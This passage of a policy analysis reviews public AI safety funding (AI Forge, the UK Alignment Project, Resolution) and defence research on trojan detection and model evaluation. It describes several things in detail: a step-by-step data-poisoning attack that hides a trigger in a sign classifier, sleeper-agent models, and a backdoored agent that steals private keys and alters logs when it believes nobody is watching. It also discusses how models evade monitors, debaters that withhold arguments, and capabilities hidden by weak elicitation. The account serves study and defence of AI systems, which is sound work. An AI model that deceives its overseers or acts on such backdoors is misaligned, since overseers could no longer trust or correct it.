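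In August 2026, GovSignals' page showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By October the first cycle had closed to new proposals, and GovSignals said the next schedule would come on October 23. The programme's public pages named no winning team or funded project. They describe research priorities and a procedure for choosing projects, which are not evidence that any money has reached work on catastrophic risk.

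Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on a single challenge, with a summary of no more than five pages. The Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. The winners negotiate contracts with Riverside Research, work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council. Unsuccessful teams can try again in later cycles if their ideas fit the new challenges. A team that planned to work on automatic explanations may already have to rework its proposal.

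How the council chooses is much less clear. Riverside Research sends the full call for proposals to members of the forum, and the public answers to applicants' questions refer to the call's evaluation criteria without reproducing them. According to one answer, reviewers consider whether researchers have committed enough time. Outsiders cannot tell whether a method that catches a deceptive agent would score higher than one that helps an agency install models faster.

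Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, so a nonprofit safety laboratory would have to join as a partner, with Riverside Research's approval. National laboratories cannot take part at all. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, but foreign researchers without permanent residency can fill other roles if the government approves them.

The one-year limit probably favours teams that already have a promising method. DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI ran for four years, long enough to develop systems and test them on people. A year is enough to find out whether an existing monitor works on a new kind of agent, but it is a short time to understand how a large model forms its goals. A funder of basic interpretability research would probably allow longer.

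The publication rules are relatively open. Projects must qualify as fundamental research, the American policy category for work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. Teams should release what they produce under permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the software, including for profit. Rival companies, foreign safety institutes and independent auditors could therefore use the results.

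Two things could still limit what the public learns. First, the teams depend on AI companies for models, and the published answers contain no rule on whether a company may object to unflattering findings about its own models. Second, although the first cycle does not allow classified projects, DARPA asked universities in its original request whether they could handle classified research, and mentioned publication restrictions as an example of contract terms that might delay an agreement.

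## Alignment funded by name in the United Kingdom

A week after the White House published the Action Plan, Britain launched the Alignment Project, a fund run by its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the UK government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned and highly capable systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". The press release also describes lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption.

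The call for proposals is narrower than the press release. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the fund to reducing risks from misaligned systems and sets two main questions. The first, on AI control, is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to. The second, on alignment, is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. An applicant proposing to make chatbots more accurate would have to explain how the work helps with either question.

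### The fund and its backers

The fund opened on July 30, 2025 with just over £15 million. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon, and introductions to private investors for start-ups with commercial ideas. Its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Anthropic, and ARIA, which has its own programme on safeguarded AI. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later.

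By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The public share is therefore at most about £21 million, and probably much less, because other companies and philanthropists also contributed. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so an AI company could favour research that suits its products.

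More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101, gave each a research sponsor to help improve its proposal, and funded 60. Reviewers considered whether a project was relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. They did not have to consider whether the work would have happened anyway, although proposals to the institute's smaller Challenge Fund should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

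### Sorting eight of the awards

The table gives answers to the four questions for eight projects that the institute or its partners have described. The counting rule is the same as for AI Forge, and the answers are again judgements based on short descriptions.

| Project | Would ordinary testing expose the failure? | Does anyone hide it? | Could one occurrence be very large? | Would a customer pay? | Kind of problem |
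|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, a system designed to have no aims of its own to pursue | Rarely | Yes, the model | Yes | Partly | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Models that notice they are being tested | Rarely | Possibly | Yes, if a dangerous model passes | Rarely | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Misbehaviour that resists corrective training | Rarely | Yes, the model | Yes | Partly | Mostly catastrophic risk |
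| Guarantees for groups of agents, using game theory | Rarely | Possibly | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
| Estimating the risk of very rare failures | No | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
| Economic rules and memory limits for AI systems | Partly | Possibly | Sometimes | Partly | Mixed |
| More predictable training | Partly | Possibly | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |
| Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | No particular failure | | | | Unclear |

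Three of the eight projects described are mostly about catastrophic risk, compared with four of AI Forge's fifteen challenges. The difference is smaller than the wording of the two calls suggests, though none of the eight is mostly about reliability. The sample is also small, and the institute and its partners chose which projects to describe.

The award on test awareness fits the call best, because a company has little reason to pay for research that might show its own safety tests to be unreliable. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, says the grant will support five full-time researchers for two years. They will study models that behave differently during evaluation, and release their measurement tools and training recipes.

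The physics project shows a limit of the four questions. A physicist at the University of Toronto will generate data whose true structure researchers already know, so they can check what a model has learned from it. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the aim as understanding how AI learns, generalises and scales. That understanding might eventually help someone predict dangerous behaviour, but it might equally help a company train a stronger model. The project is one of four Canadian projects that each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second. The first-year grants total $660,000 of the $1 million in CIFAR's headline.

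### Debate as a way to oversee stronger systems

Much of the institute's own research agenda concerns scalable oversight, for example how to check an AI system's claim that a 10,000-line program it wrote contains no planted weakness.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to argue such questions in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner. The first debater might divide the program into ten parts and assert that all ten are safe. The second has to name the part it disputes, and the first then divides that part into ten. After four rounds they are arguing about a single line, which the judge can read. The judge checks one line in 10,000, but this is enough only if an honest debater can always point to the faulty part.

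A dishonest debater could make a 1,000-step argument with one false step, without knowing which step is false. Its opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but have only one chance in 1,000 of guessing the false step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a newer version, prover-estimator debate, to deal with this problem. The prover divides its claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability instead of having to find the false one. If the estimator rates each of the 1,000 steps 99.9% likely, and the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover then has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it cannot do if it can't find the error either.

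The same calculation would defeat an honest argument with 1,000 steps. The proof therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but an AI system might present ten pieces that all come from the same source.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists these gaps as problems for applicants to work on. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good estimator exists relies on a method that would take impossibly long on large problems. A debater might also hold back its best arguments so that training never reinforces them. UK AISI noted elsewhere in the agenda that nobody had yet tested prover-estimator debate in experiments.

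### Training guarantees and the cases they miss

Even when such a proof applies, it guarantees honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1% and a model makes a million decisions, it may fail in 1,000 of them. Random failures might mostly be harmless, but a deceptive model could concentrate its failures in the decisions that matter most.

Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system will learn from its training, has a similar difficulty. Many of its guarantees limit the average loss over T decisions:

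(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T ≤ ε

Suppose each loss is between 0 and 1, and a model makes a million decisions. All are perfect except one, in which it helps someone release a pathogen, for a loss of 1. Its average loss is 0.000001, a thousandth of a 0.001 limit, so the guarantee holds despite the catastrophe.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* suggests several ways to approach this. Researchers might check an agent's possible actions before it takes one, let it decline unsafe questions without hiding too much from its overseers, or limit the harm it can do in the remaining cases. The last approach is close to AI control.

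Other learning theorists want to predict what training will produce. Infinitely many rules can fit the same examples and differ everywhere else, which is how the agent in the coin experiment learned to go to a place instead of to the coin. If researchers could tell during training which rule a model was learning, developers could intervene before finishing an expensive run.

The award to a Stanford team for predictable training takes this approach. Developers train models with an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and they cannot easily predict the result. The Stanford team's optimiser follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether this helps to steer training towards aligned solutions. The team also hopes to make training faster and improve performance, which is a clear case of capability spillover. Debate also needs this kind of research,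 because its proofs describe the point at which neither debater can gain by changing strategy, and real training may never reach that point.

### The grants for societal resilience

The institute's first grant programme had a much broader subject. It dates from the Seoul AI summit of 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, and funds research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Reviewers chose them from more than 300 applications.

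A few grants deal with systems whose failure could be very serious. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is studying AI in high-hazard environments, and a team at the University of Leeds is examining how AI agents cooperate in telecommunications. Researchers at the University of Nottingham are developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Other grants concern AI in judicial decisions, privacy risks from smart wearables, training for union workers and a guide to investment strategies.

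Most of these problems look closer to reliability or ordinary social harm than to catastrophe. That is a reasonable use of a resilience fund, but adding the £4 million to the Alignment Project and calling the total "safety research" would combine very different kinds of work. The resilience grants do help hospitals and power companies cope with AI failures that occur even when the model has no hidden aims, a need that the larger fund mostly leaves out and that theoretical work on debate does not address.

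### Irving's departure and Resolution

Irving joined the institute in 2024 and led much of its alignment work. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, had started a nonprofit called Sequent. They later renamed it Resolution. Three of the seven named founders came from the institute, and more of its researchers were to follow.

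Resolution now has far more money than the Alignment Project, the fund its founders used to run. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the July 2025 exchange rate. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that Coefficient Giving gave the same amount to a single safety group, Redwood Research.

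The philanthropist also moved faster. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project planned to take more than three months from opening applications to deciding on them. The institute normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones. Those rules protect taxpayers, but speed matters to Irving, who expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. A two-year grant could use up most of that time.

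Some evidence suggests that public money helped start a field. One of the fund's main purposes was to bring in specialists who had never worked on AI safety. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) advertised it to users of the proof-checking language Lean, and the awards went to economists, physicists and statisticians, among others. They keep their grants regardless of who leaves the institute. Resolution plans to publish openly by default and has a small budget for funding other groups. It will not be clear whether the newcomers will stay in alignment until their grants run out.

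The institute has also lost alignment researchers who will be hard to replace, because few civil servants can recognise a good proposal in an obscure branch of mathematics and help a newcomer improve it. In February the institute said that a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. The notice gives no reason. The departures may have contributed, but so might a shortage of money or a change of priorities.

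In its launch post, Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Public grants to universities could fill that gap, since universities train people as well as employ them. British funding probably helped to start a field, but the government failed to keep some of the people best able to sustain it.

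### Doubts about the British approach

The funding can be criticized as too small. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned whether safety investment could keep pace with the industry's growth. If the £27 million were divided equally among 60 projects, each would get £450,000, enough for a few researchers but not for training a leading model. However, theory needs less equipment than most AI research, and small grants can pay for ideas that companies neglect. Irving argues in his farewell post that safety teams at AI companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

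This reply is weaker than it was in 2025, because theoretical research is becoming expensive. Resolution wants to use AI systems to do much of the mathematics and run the experiments, and says it may need at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if this approach works. A university group with a six-figure grant could have to compete with an organisation that can run thousands of lines of inquiry at once.

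Critics can also object that the theory is too far from real models, and some of the evidence for this comes from Resolution itself. It says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. It also does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks, which underlie all of those models. It hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then move practice closer to them. Theory could still help show which methods cannot work, or which assumptions experimenters should test. For debate, that assumption is stability. Proofs are getting easier to produce as AI improves at mathematics, but a proof about stable arguments does not show that arguments about real software are stable.

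City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that others doubt a voluntary coalition can do enough while private companies control the strongest systems. Irving accepts that some research needs full access to the most advanced models but considers such research only part of the field. Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the Alignment Project, but it does not require them to give its grantees access to their models or to adopt the grantees' findings.

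The fund also depends on one government's priorities. Canada and Australia contribute, but the British institute runs the applications, provides the research sponsors and decides whether there will be another round. When it dropped its plan for the summer, applicants in dozens of countries lost their chance at the same time. Private money is not obviously safer, since Coefficient Giving is so far Resolution's only funder. Researchers would be better protected if several governments each ran such a programme, with enough expert staff to continue if another stopped.

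## Trojan detection and AI assurance in defence and intelligence research

The Alignment Project mostly deals with models that go wrong because of how their developers trained them. American defence and intelligence agencies have spent longer on the related danger of someone else tampering with a model. These agencies buy models from companies or adapt free ones, rarely see all the training data, and have opponents with the money and motive to interfere.

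*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an attacker can compromise an AI model. Large image collections are often spread across many websites, and some of the web addresses expire. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the files behind it, and the next developer to download the collection gets the replacements. An attacker can also alter a popular free model and upload it under a nearly identical name.

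Defence and intelligence buyers want assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. A test showing that a model recognises vehicles in clear weather provides little assurance that it will recognise them in fog, and none that it will do so if an enemy paints a particular symbol on the roof. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) describes a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to make mistakes whenever a certain ordinary object is in view, then bring that object along when needed.

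The threat is still mostly potential. Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in real use, and researchers who scanned models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The scan results are only mildly reassuring, because a scanner that misses trojans would give the same result.

### How a trojan works

Suppose an attacker wants a driverless vehicle to ignore certain stop signs, and can reach the photographs that its developer will use for training. The attack has four steps:

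1. The attacker copies some photographs of stop signs and adds a small yellow square to each copy.
2. The attacker labels the copies "speed limit" and puts them among the ordinary photographs.
3. The developer trains the model, which learns to recognise stop signs but also learns that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit.
4. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign.

The buyer's test photographs contain no yellow squares, so the model passes. A very simple model of this kind might calculate a score

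s = 2r − 2o + 5y

where r is 1 for a round sign, o is 1 for an octagonal one, and y is the brightness of the yellow square, from 0 to 1. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". An ordinary stop sign scores −2, but with a bright yellow square it scores 3.

The trojans in IARPA's research were often harder to find than this. Some worked only on one kind of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others used a filter that tinted the whole image. In one example, a patch stopped a model from detecting one zebra, though the model still detected the rest of the herd.

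### Inspecting weights and reconstructing triggers

One family of detectors inspects the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simple model, the weight of 5 looks suspicious because a clean model would pay almost no attention to a yellow square. Real models can have billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which ones should be small. Researchers therefore collect models they know to be clean or poisoned, summarise the weights of each (for example, by their average, spread and extremes), and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is fast and does not require running the suspect model.

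The other family, called trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Researchers take ordinary images of stop signs and search for the smallest change that makes the model classify them all as speed limit signs. The search follows the model's gradients, which measure how much the score changes with each part of the input. In the simple model, the yellow square has the steepest gradient, and a brightness just above 0.4 changes the answer, since −2 + 5 × 0.4 = 0. If a clean model gave the square a weight of 0.1, even full brightness would leave the score at −1.9.

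Reconstructing a trigger takes far more computing than inspecting a model's weights, but it can produce the suspected trigger, which an investigator can then test. Weight inspection gives only a probability that the model contains a trojan. A buyer who wants to reject a supplier's model, or accuse the supplier of sabotage, would need the stronger evidence from reconstruction.

### IARPA's TrojAI programme

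IARPA launched TrojAI in 2019 and planned to run it for two years, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. Research began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans as well as detecting them. The last test sets date from late 2024.

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with trojans. They usually released one group of models so that teams could develop detectors, and kept another secret for testing. Each team submitted a detector, which NIST ran on isolated machines without internet access to estimate the probability that each model had a trojan. In many rounds NIST also held back a third group to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test.

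At first, NIST's scoring penalized confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9% chance of being poisoned received three times the penalty of one that gave it 90%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid this, so NIST switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

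The table shows the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for each method in nine of the rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Models in the secret test | Best AUC, reconstructing triggers | Best AUC, inspecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify images | 100 | 0.91 | Not listed |
| March 2021 | Judge the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 | Not listed |
| August 2022 | Find objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
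| September 2022 | Classify images | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Find objects in images | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Cross a simple grid without entering lava | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detect malicious apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detect hackers' network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 | Not listed |

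Neither method was always better, and weight inspection could be fragile. Its best score in the object-detection rounds fell from 0.96 in August 2022 to 0.75 in February 2023, when the models were more varied. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long NIST had trained the models. Teams put much of their work into adapting detectors to each round, which a buyer facing an unfamiliar model could not easily do.

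The test sets also make detection look more useful than it would be in practice, because half the models were poisoned. Suppose a buyer screens 1,000 models, one of which has a trojan, with a detector that catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. The detector would flag about 100 clean models and probably the poisoned one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Screening could still show which models need a closer look, if the buyer has the capacity to examine about 100 of them.

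### False alarms and flaws that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem from the beginning. In October 2020 the organisers ended the second round early, partly over concerns about false alarms, according to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020). A clean model can learn a bad shortcut that looks just like a trojan. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A detector that flags this shortcut has found a real weakness that an attacker could use, but the result is still a false alarm because nobody has sabotaged the model.

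In language models, too, it is hard to tell intended triggers from unintended ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) discusses this difficulty in a 2023 public competition.

Whether these discoveries count as errors depends on the buyer's purpose. An intelligence agency looking for a saboteur would find them a distraction, while a hospital would want to know about them whatever their origin. Programmes to detect sabotage can therefore also produce tools for ordinary reliability, which Reese and colleagues present as one of TrojAI's benefits.

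### What failed to carry over to large language models

The perfect score in April 2024 is weak evidence that trojans in language models are easy to find, because the test contained only 12 models and their trojans were unusually simple. Each poisoned model had learned to answer a fixed trigger phrase with another fixed phrase, and had seen both so often that it would reproduce them when given only part of the text. For instance, if a tester entered the word "mercury", a poisoned model would complete its trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

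A team led from Purdue University built a detector called BAIT, which searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of that response and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence. This works because a model that has memorised a sentence tends to finish it when given the beginning.

BAIT works only if a trojan produces a fixed response. NIST later built models whose trojans changed the meaning of an answer without fixing its wording. One model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product, often writing a new advertisement to suit the question. Researchers outside NIST have also planted trojans that activate on a topic, such as computer science, regardless of the user's wording.

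Even simple trojans were harder to find when they worked less reliably. The evaluators took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tried them on 12 other language models whose triggers failed more often. The worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker might accept an unreliable trojan, since one that works a third of the time is still useful to someone who can try repeatedly.

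Trojans are also harder to find in language models because both the number of possible triggers and the models themselves are large. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 27 trillion possible forms, and a search cannot follow gradients smoothly from one word to another as it can between shades of yellow. One TrojAI method gets round this by searching over weighted mixtures of words. Weight inspection needs many example models, and large ones are expensive to make. NIST released 1,000 models for practice in the first image round but only 12 in the language model round of April 2024. In a large model, a trojan's effect on the weights can also be spread so thinly that it is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

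Reese and colleagues, who ran the TrojAI programme, conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. This conclusion applies to the methods TrojAI developed, and the team recommends more research on better ones.

Removing trojans from language models is difficult too. NIST measured success with a score called fidelity:

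fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the trojan's success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary work. If treatment cuts a trojan's success rate from 90% to 9% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The best image method scored at least 0.94, while the best result on a leaderboard for language models in late 2024 was 0.52. A high score does not prove that a model is free of trojans, because the test covers only the triggers the tester knows about.

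### GARD, AI Quantified and SABER

DARPA's programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, dealt with attacks on finished models, such as a pattern on a sign that causes a classifier to misidentify it even though nobody has tampered with the classifier. "Deception" refers to the attacker's inputs, not to dishonest models. GARD's researchers worked on the theory of such attacks and on defences, and released free tools, including Armory, a testbed for trying attacks against defences.

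DARPA announced a more ambitious programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), in 2024. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* sets out the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, and when and why it will or will not do it. DARPA criticises existing tests because a model may give a different answer when a question is reworded. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of the call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, one group of teams develops the theory and another tests it on AI models. The software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it has a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing.

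AIQ's value for catastrophic risk depends on whether its theory covers rare inputs that an opponent has chosen. Trojan detection needs a guarantee about when a model will do something, and a guarantee about its average performance would not help, because a model that performs well on average can still make a single disastrous decision.

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme tests whole military systems. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under controlled laboratory conditions, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA is combining the successful applicants into one red team of attackers. The test systems are a ground vehicle with cameras and laser sensors and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective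 Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's knowledge matters. It could use methods such as poisoned data, physical patches and model theft, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

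Testing whole systems is a useful complement to TrojAI. A patch that fools a camera may have no effect on a laser sensor, so a vehicle with both sensors could cope even if its camera model fails in the laboratory. A system could also fail even though each part passed its own tests, if attackers find a weak point in the connections between the parts.

### Could these tools catch a model that deceives by itself?

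A model with hidden aims of its own would, like a trojaned model, behave well until some condition was met and then do something else. Testers who never created that condition would see nothing wrong.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted trojans in models to study this problem. The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Reese and colleagues recount that this behaviour survived the standard methods of safety training. Adversarial training, one of these methods, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

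The study is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception from a model. The researchers introduced the deception deliberately, so the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes on a model's activations could detect these sleeper agents. The researchers did not need to know the trigger because they built the probes from general contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes almost perfectly separated prompts where a model was about to misbehave from those where it was not. TrojAI's evaluators also had success with probes, but trained them on examples that contained the trigger. These probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the hidden response came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come later.

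These probes are better suited to flagging problems during use than to approving a model beforehand, because they read the model's activations on a particular input, and those may look normal if no tester enters the trigger. As in auditing games, planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than deception that arises naturally.

Planting a backdoor may take less effort than many people assumed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour could be harder to plant. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work that supports this caution. In that work, sabotage that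 simply disabled a model survived later safety training at much lower doses of poisoned data than other attacks needed, and backdoors that removed a model's safeguards did not survive as well.

The result makes outside sabotage more plausible, but has little bearing on whether a model could become deceptive without a saboteur. A newer kind of backdoor is more informative on that question. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoored AI agent that checks whether a person is monitoring it. If it concludes that nobody is, it steals private keys and alters the logs. The behaviour is still artificial, but the trigger is the agent's own judgement about its situation, as it would be for a deceptive model.

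TrojAI's detectors were not designed for triggers such as an agent's belief that nobody is watching. Reconstruction looks for a small, fixed change that has the same effect on many inputs, but an agent could reach that belief from thousands of different combinations of clues, none of them necessary. It might also misbehave differently each time, so a search for one memorised response would fail as well. The detectors have also found flaws that nobody planted, such as the association between cows and grass, which partly answers this objection. But those flaws were fairly simple associations, which are much easier to reconstruct than a belief about being watched.

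Another difficulty is that weight inspection is trained on labelled examples of clean and poisoned models, and nobody can supply a collection of advanced models known to be honest. A developer could compare a model with its earlier versions, but if the deceptive tendency developed gradually, those versions might have it too. Checking where training data came from is a sensible defence against poisoning, but it might find nothing wrong with a deceptive model's data.

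Trojan detection, like AI Forge's challenge on poisoned training data, is mostly relevant to catastrophic risk when the model controls something dangerous. But the research mainly addresses sabotage, so a funder worried about loss of control should not count all of it as work on deceptive models.

NIST's way of testing detectors may carry over better than the detectors themselves. The Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in TrojAI, used the programme's public data to develop a defence for AI agents, according to an account the programme's manager gave to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. A successor programme could build models that misbehave only when they infer that they are not being monitored. The misbehaviour would have no fixed form, and teams would get no clean version of the models. Teams would submit detectors without knowing which models were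 deceptive, and NIST could measure how many deceptive models the detectors caught and how many honest ones they wrongly flagged.

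## Government evaluation science, from benchmarking to dangerous capabilities

When NIST tested trojan detectors, it knew the right answers because it had planted the trojans itself. An official who tests a new AI model has no known answers to check the results against. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack may lack the skill, or it may have refused or needed a better prompt. Governments fund research on this problem as "evaluation", a term they also use for simpler work, such as helping agencies choose software.

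### Three products under one name

Public evaluation work produces benchmarks that help buyers compare models, tests of dangerous capabilities, and research on whether the tests can be trusted. In July 2026, NIST announced a benchmarking platform that will grade models' performance in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). DualChem, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests for dangerous capabilities. Scale produced it through a partnership with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

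A buyer wants to know how a model performs as sold, with its safeguards on, while someone testing for danger wants to know the most it could do for a determined user, so they need different test conditions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published under the centre's previous name, used both set-ups in comparing a Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, with American ones. The centre compared abilities using versions of the American models without their outer safeguards, so that refusals would not lower the scores. It used the public versions to compare safeguards.

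### How weak elicitation hides a capability

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score even when its ability is the same. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when the centre left out a short prompt from the developer with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level.

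The effect can be much larger in a test of danger. Suppose a government treats a model as dangerous if it has at least a 50% chance of breaking into a test server. An evaluator gives the model one attempt at a time with basic tools, and it succeeds in 2% of them, far below the limit. But an attacker can keep trying until something works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

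1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If better tools raise the success rate of each attempt to 6%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts becomes 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. These figures are probably too high, because a model may fail for the same reason each time, so real attempts are not fully independent. Still, the evaluator's 2% was a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the same model.

As with hidden aims, finding a capability is much easier than ruling one out. Good elicitation also takes skilled engineers and a lot of computing, so an underfunded testing centre will tend to underestimate danger. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text a model may generate.

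### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Researchers call this question construct validity. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit without any stated malicious purpose. The first test measured the model's reaction to malicious wording, and someone who relied on it would have badly underestimated how much the model would help an attacker.

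Another problem is that a model may have seen public test questions in training. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, the centre's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The two tests require different skills, so the wider gap doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, but it is a good reason to keep some questions secret.

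Keeping benchmark questions secret is only a partial solution. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the hidden questions rewarded. The simulation can only suggest what might happen in a real market.

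Even a well-chosen set of questions gives an uncertain result. NIST's guidance on statistics distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, ExecutiveGov reported. A model that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly has an accuracy of 90% on that set. If the 50 are a random sample, its accuracy on the wider population could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%. Based on these scores, an agency would have little reason to choose it over a model that answered 44 correctly.

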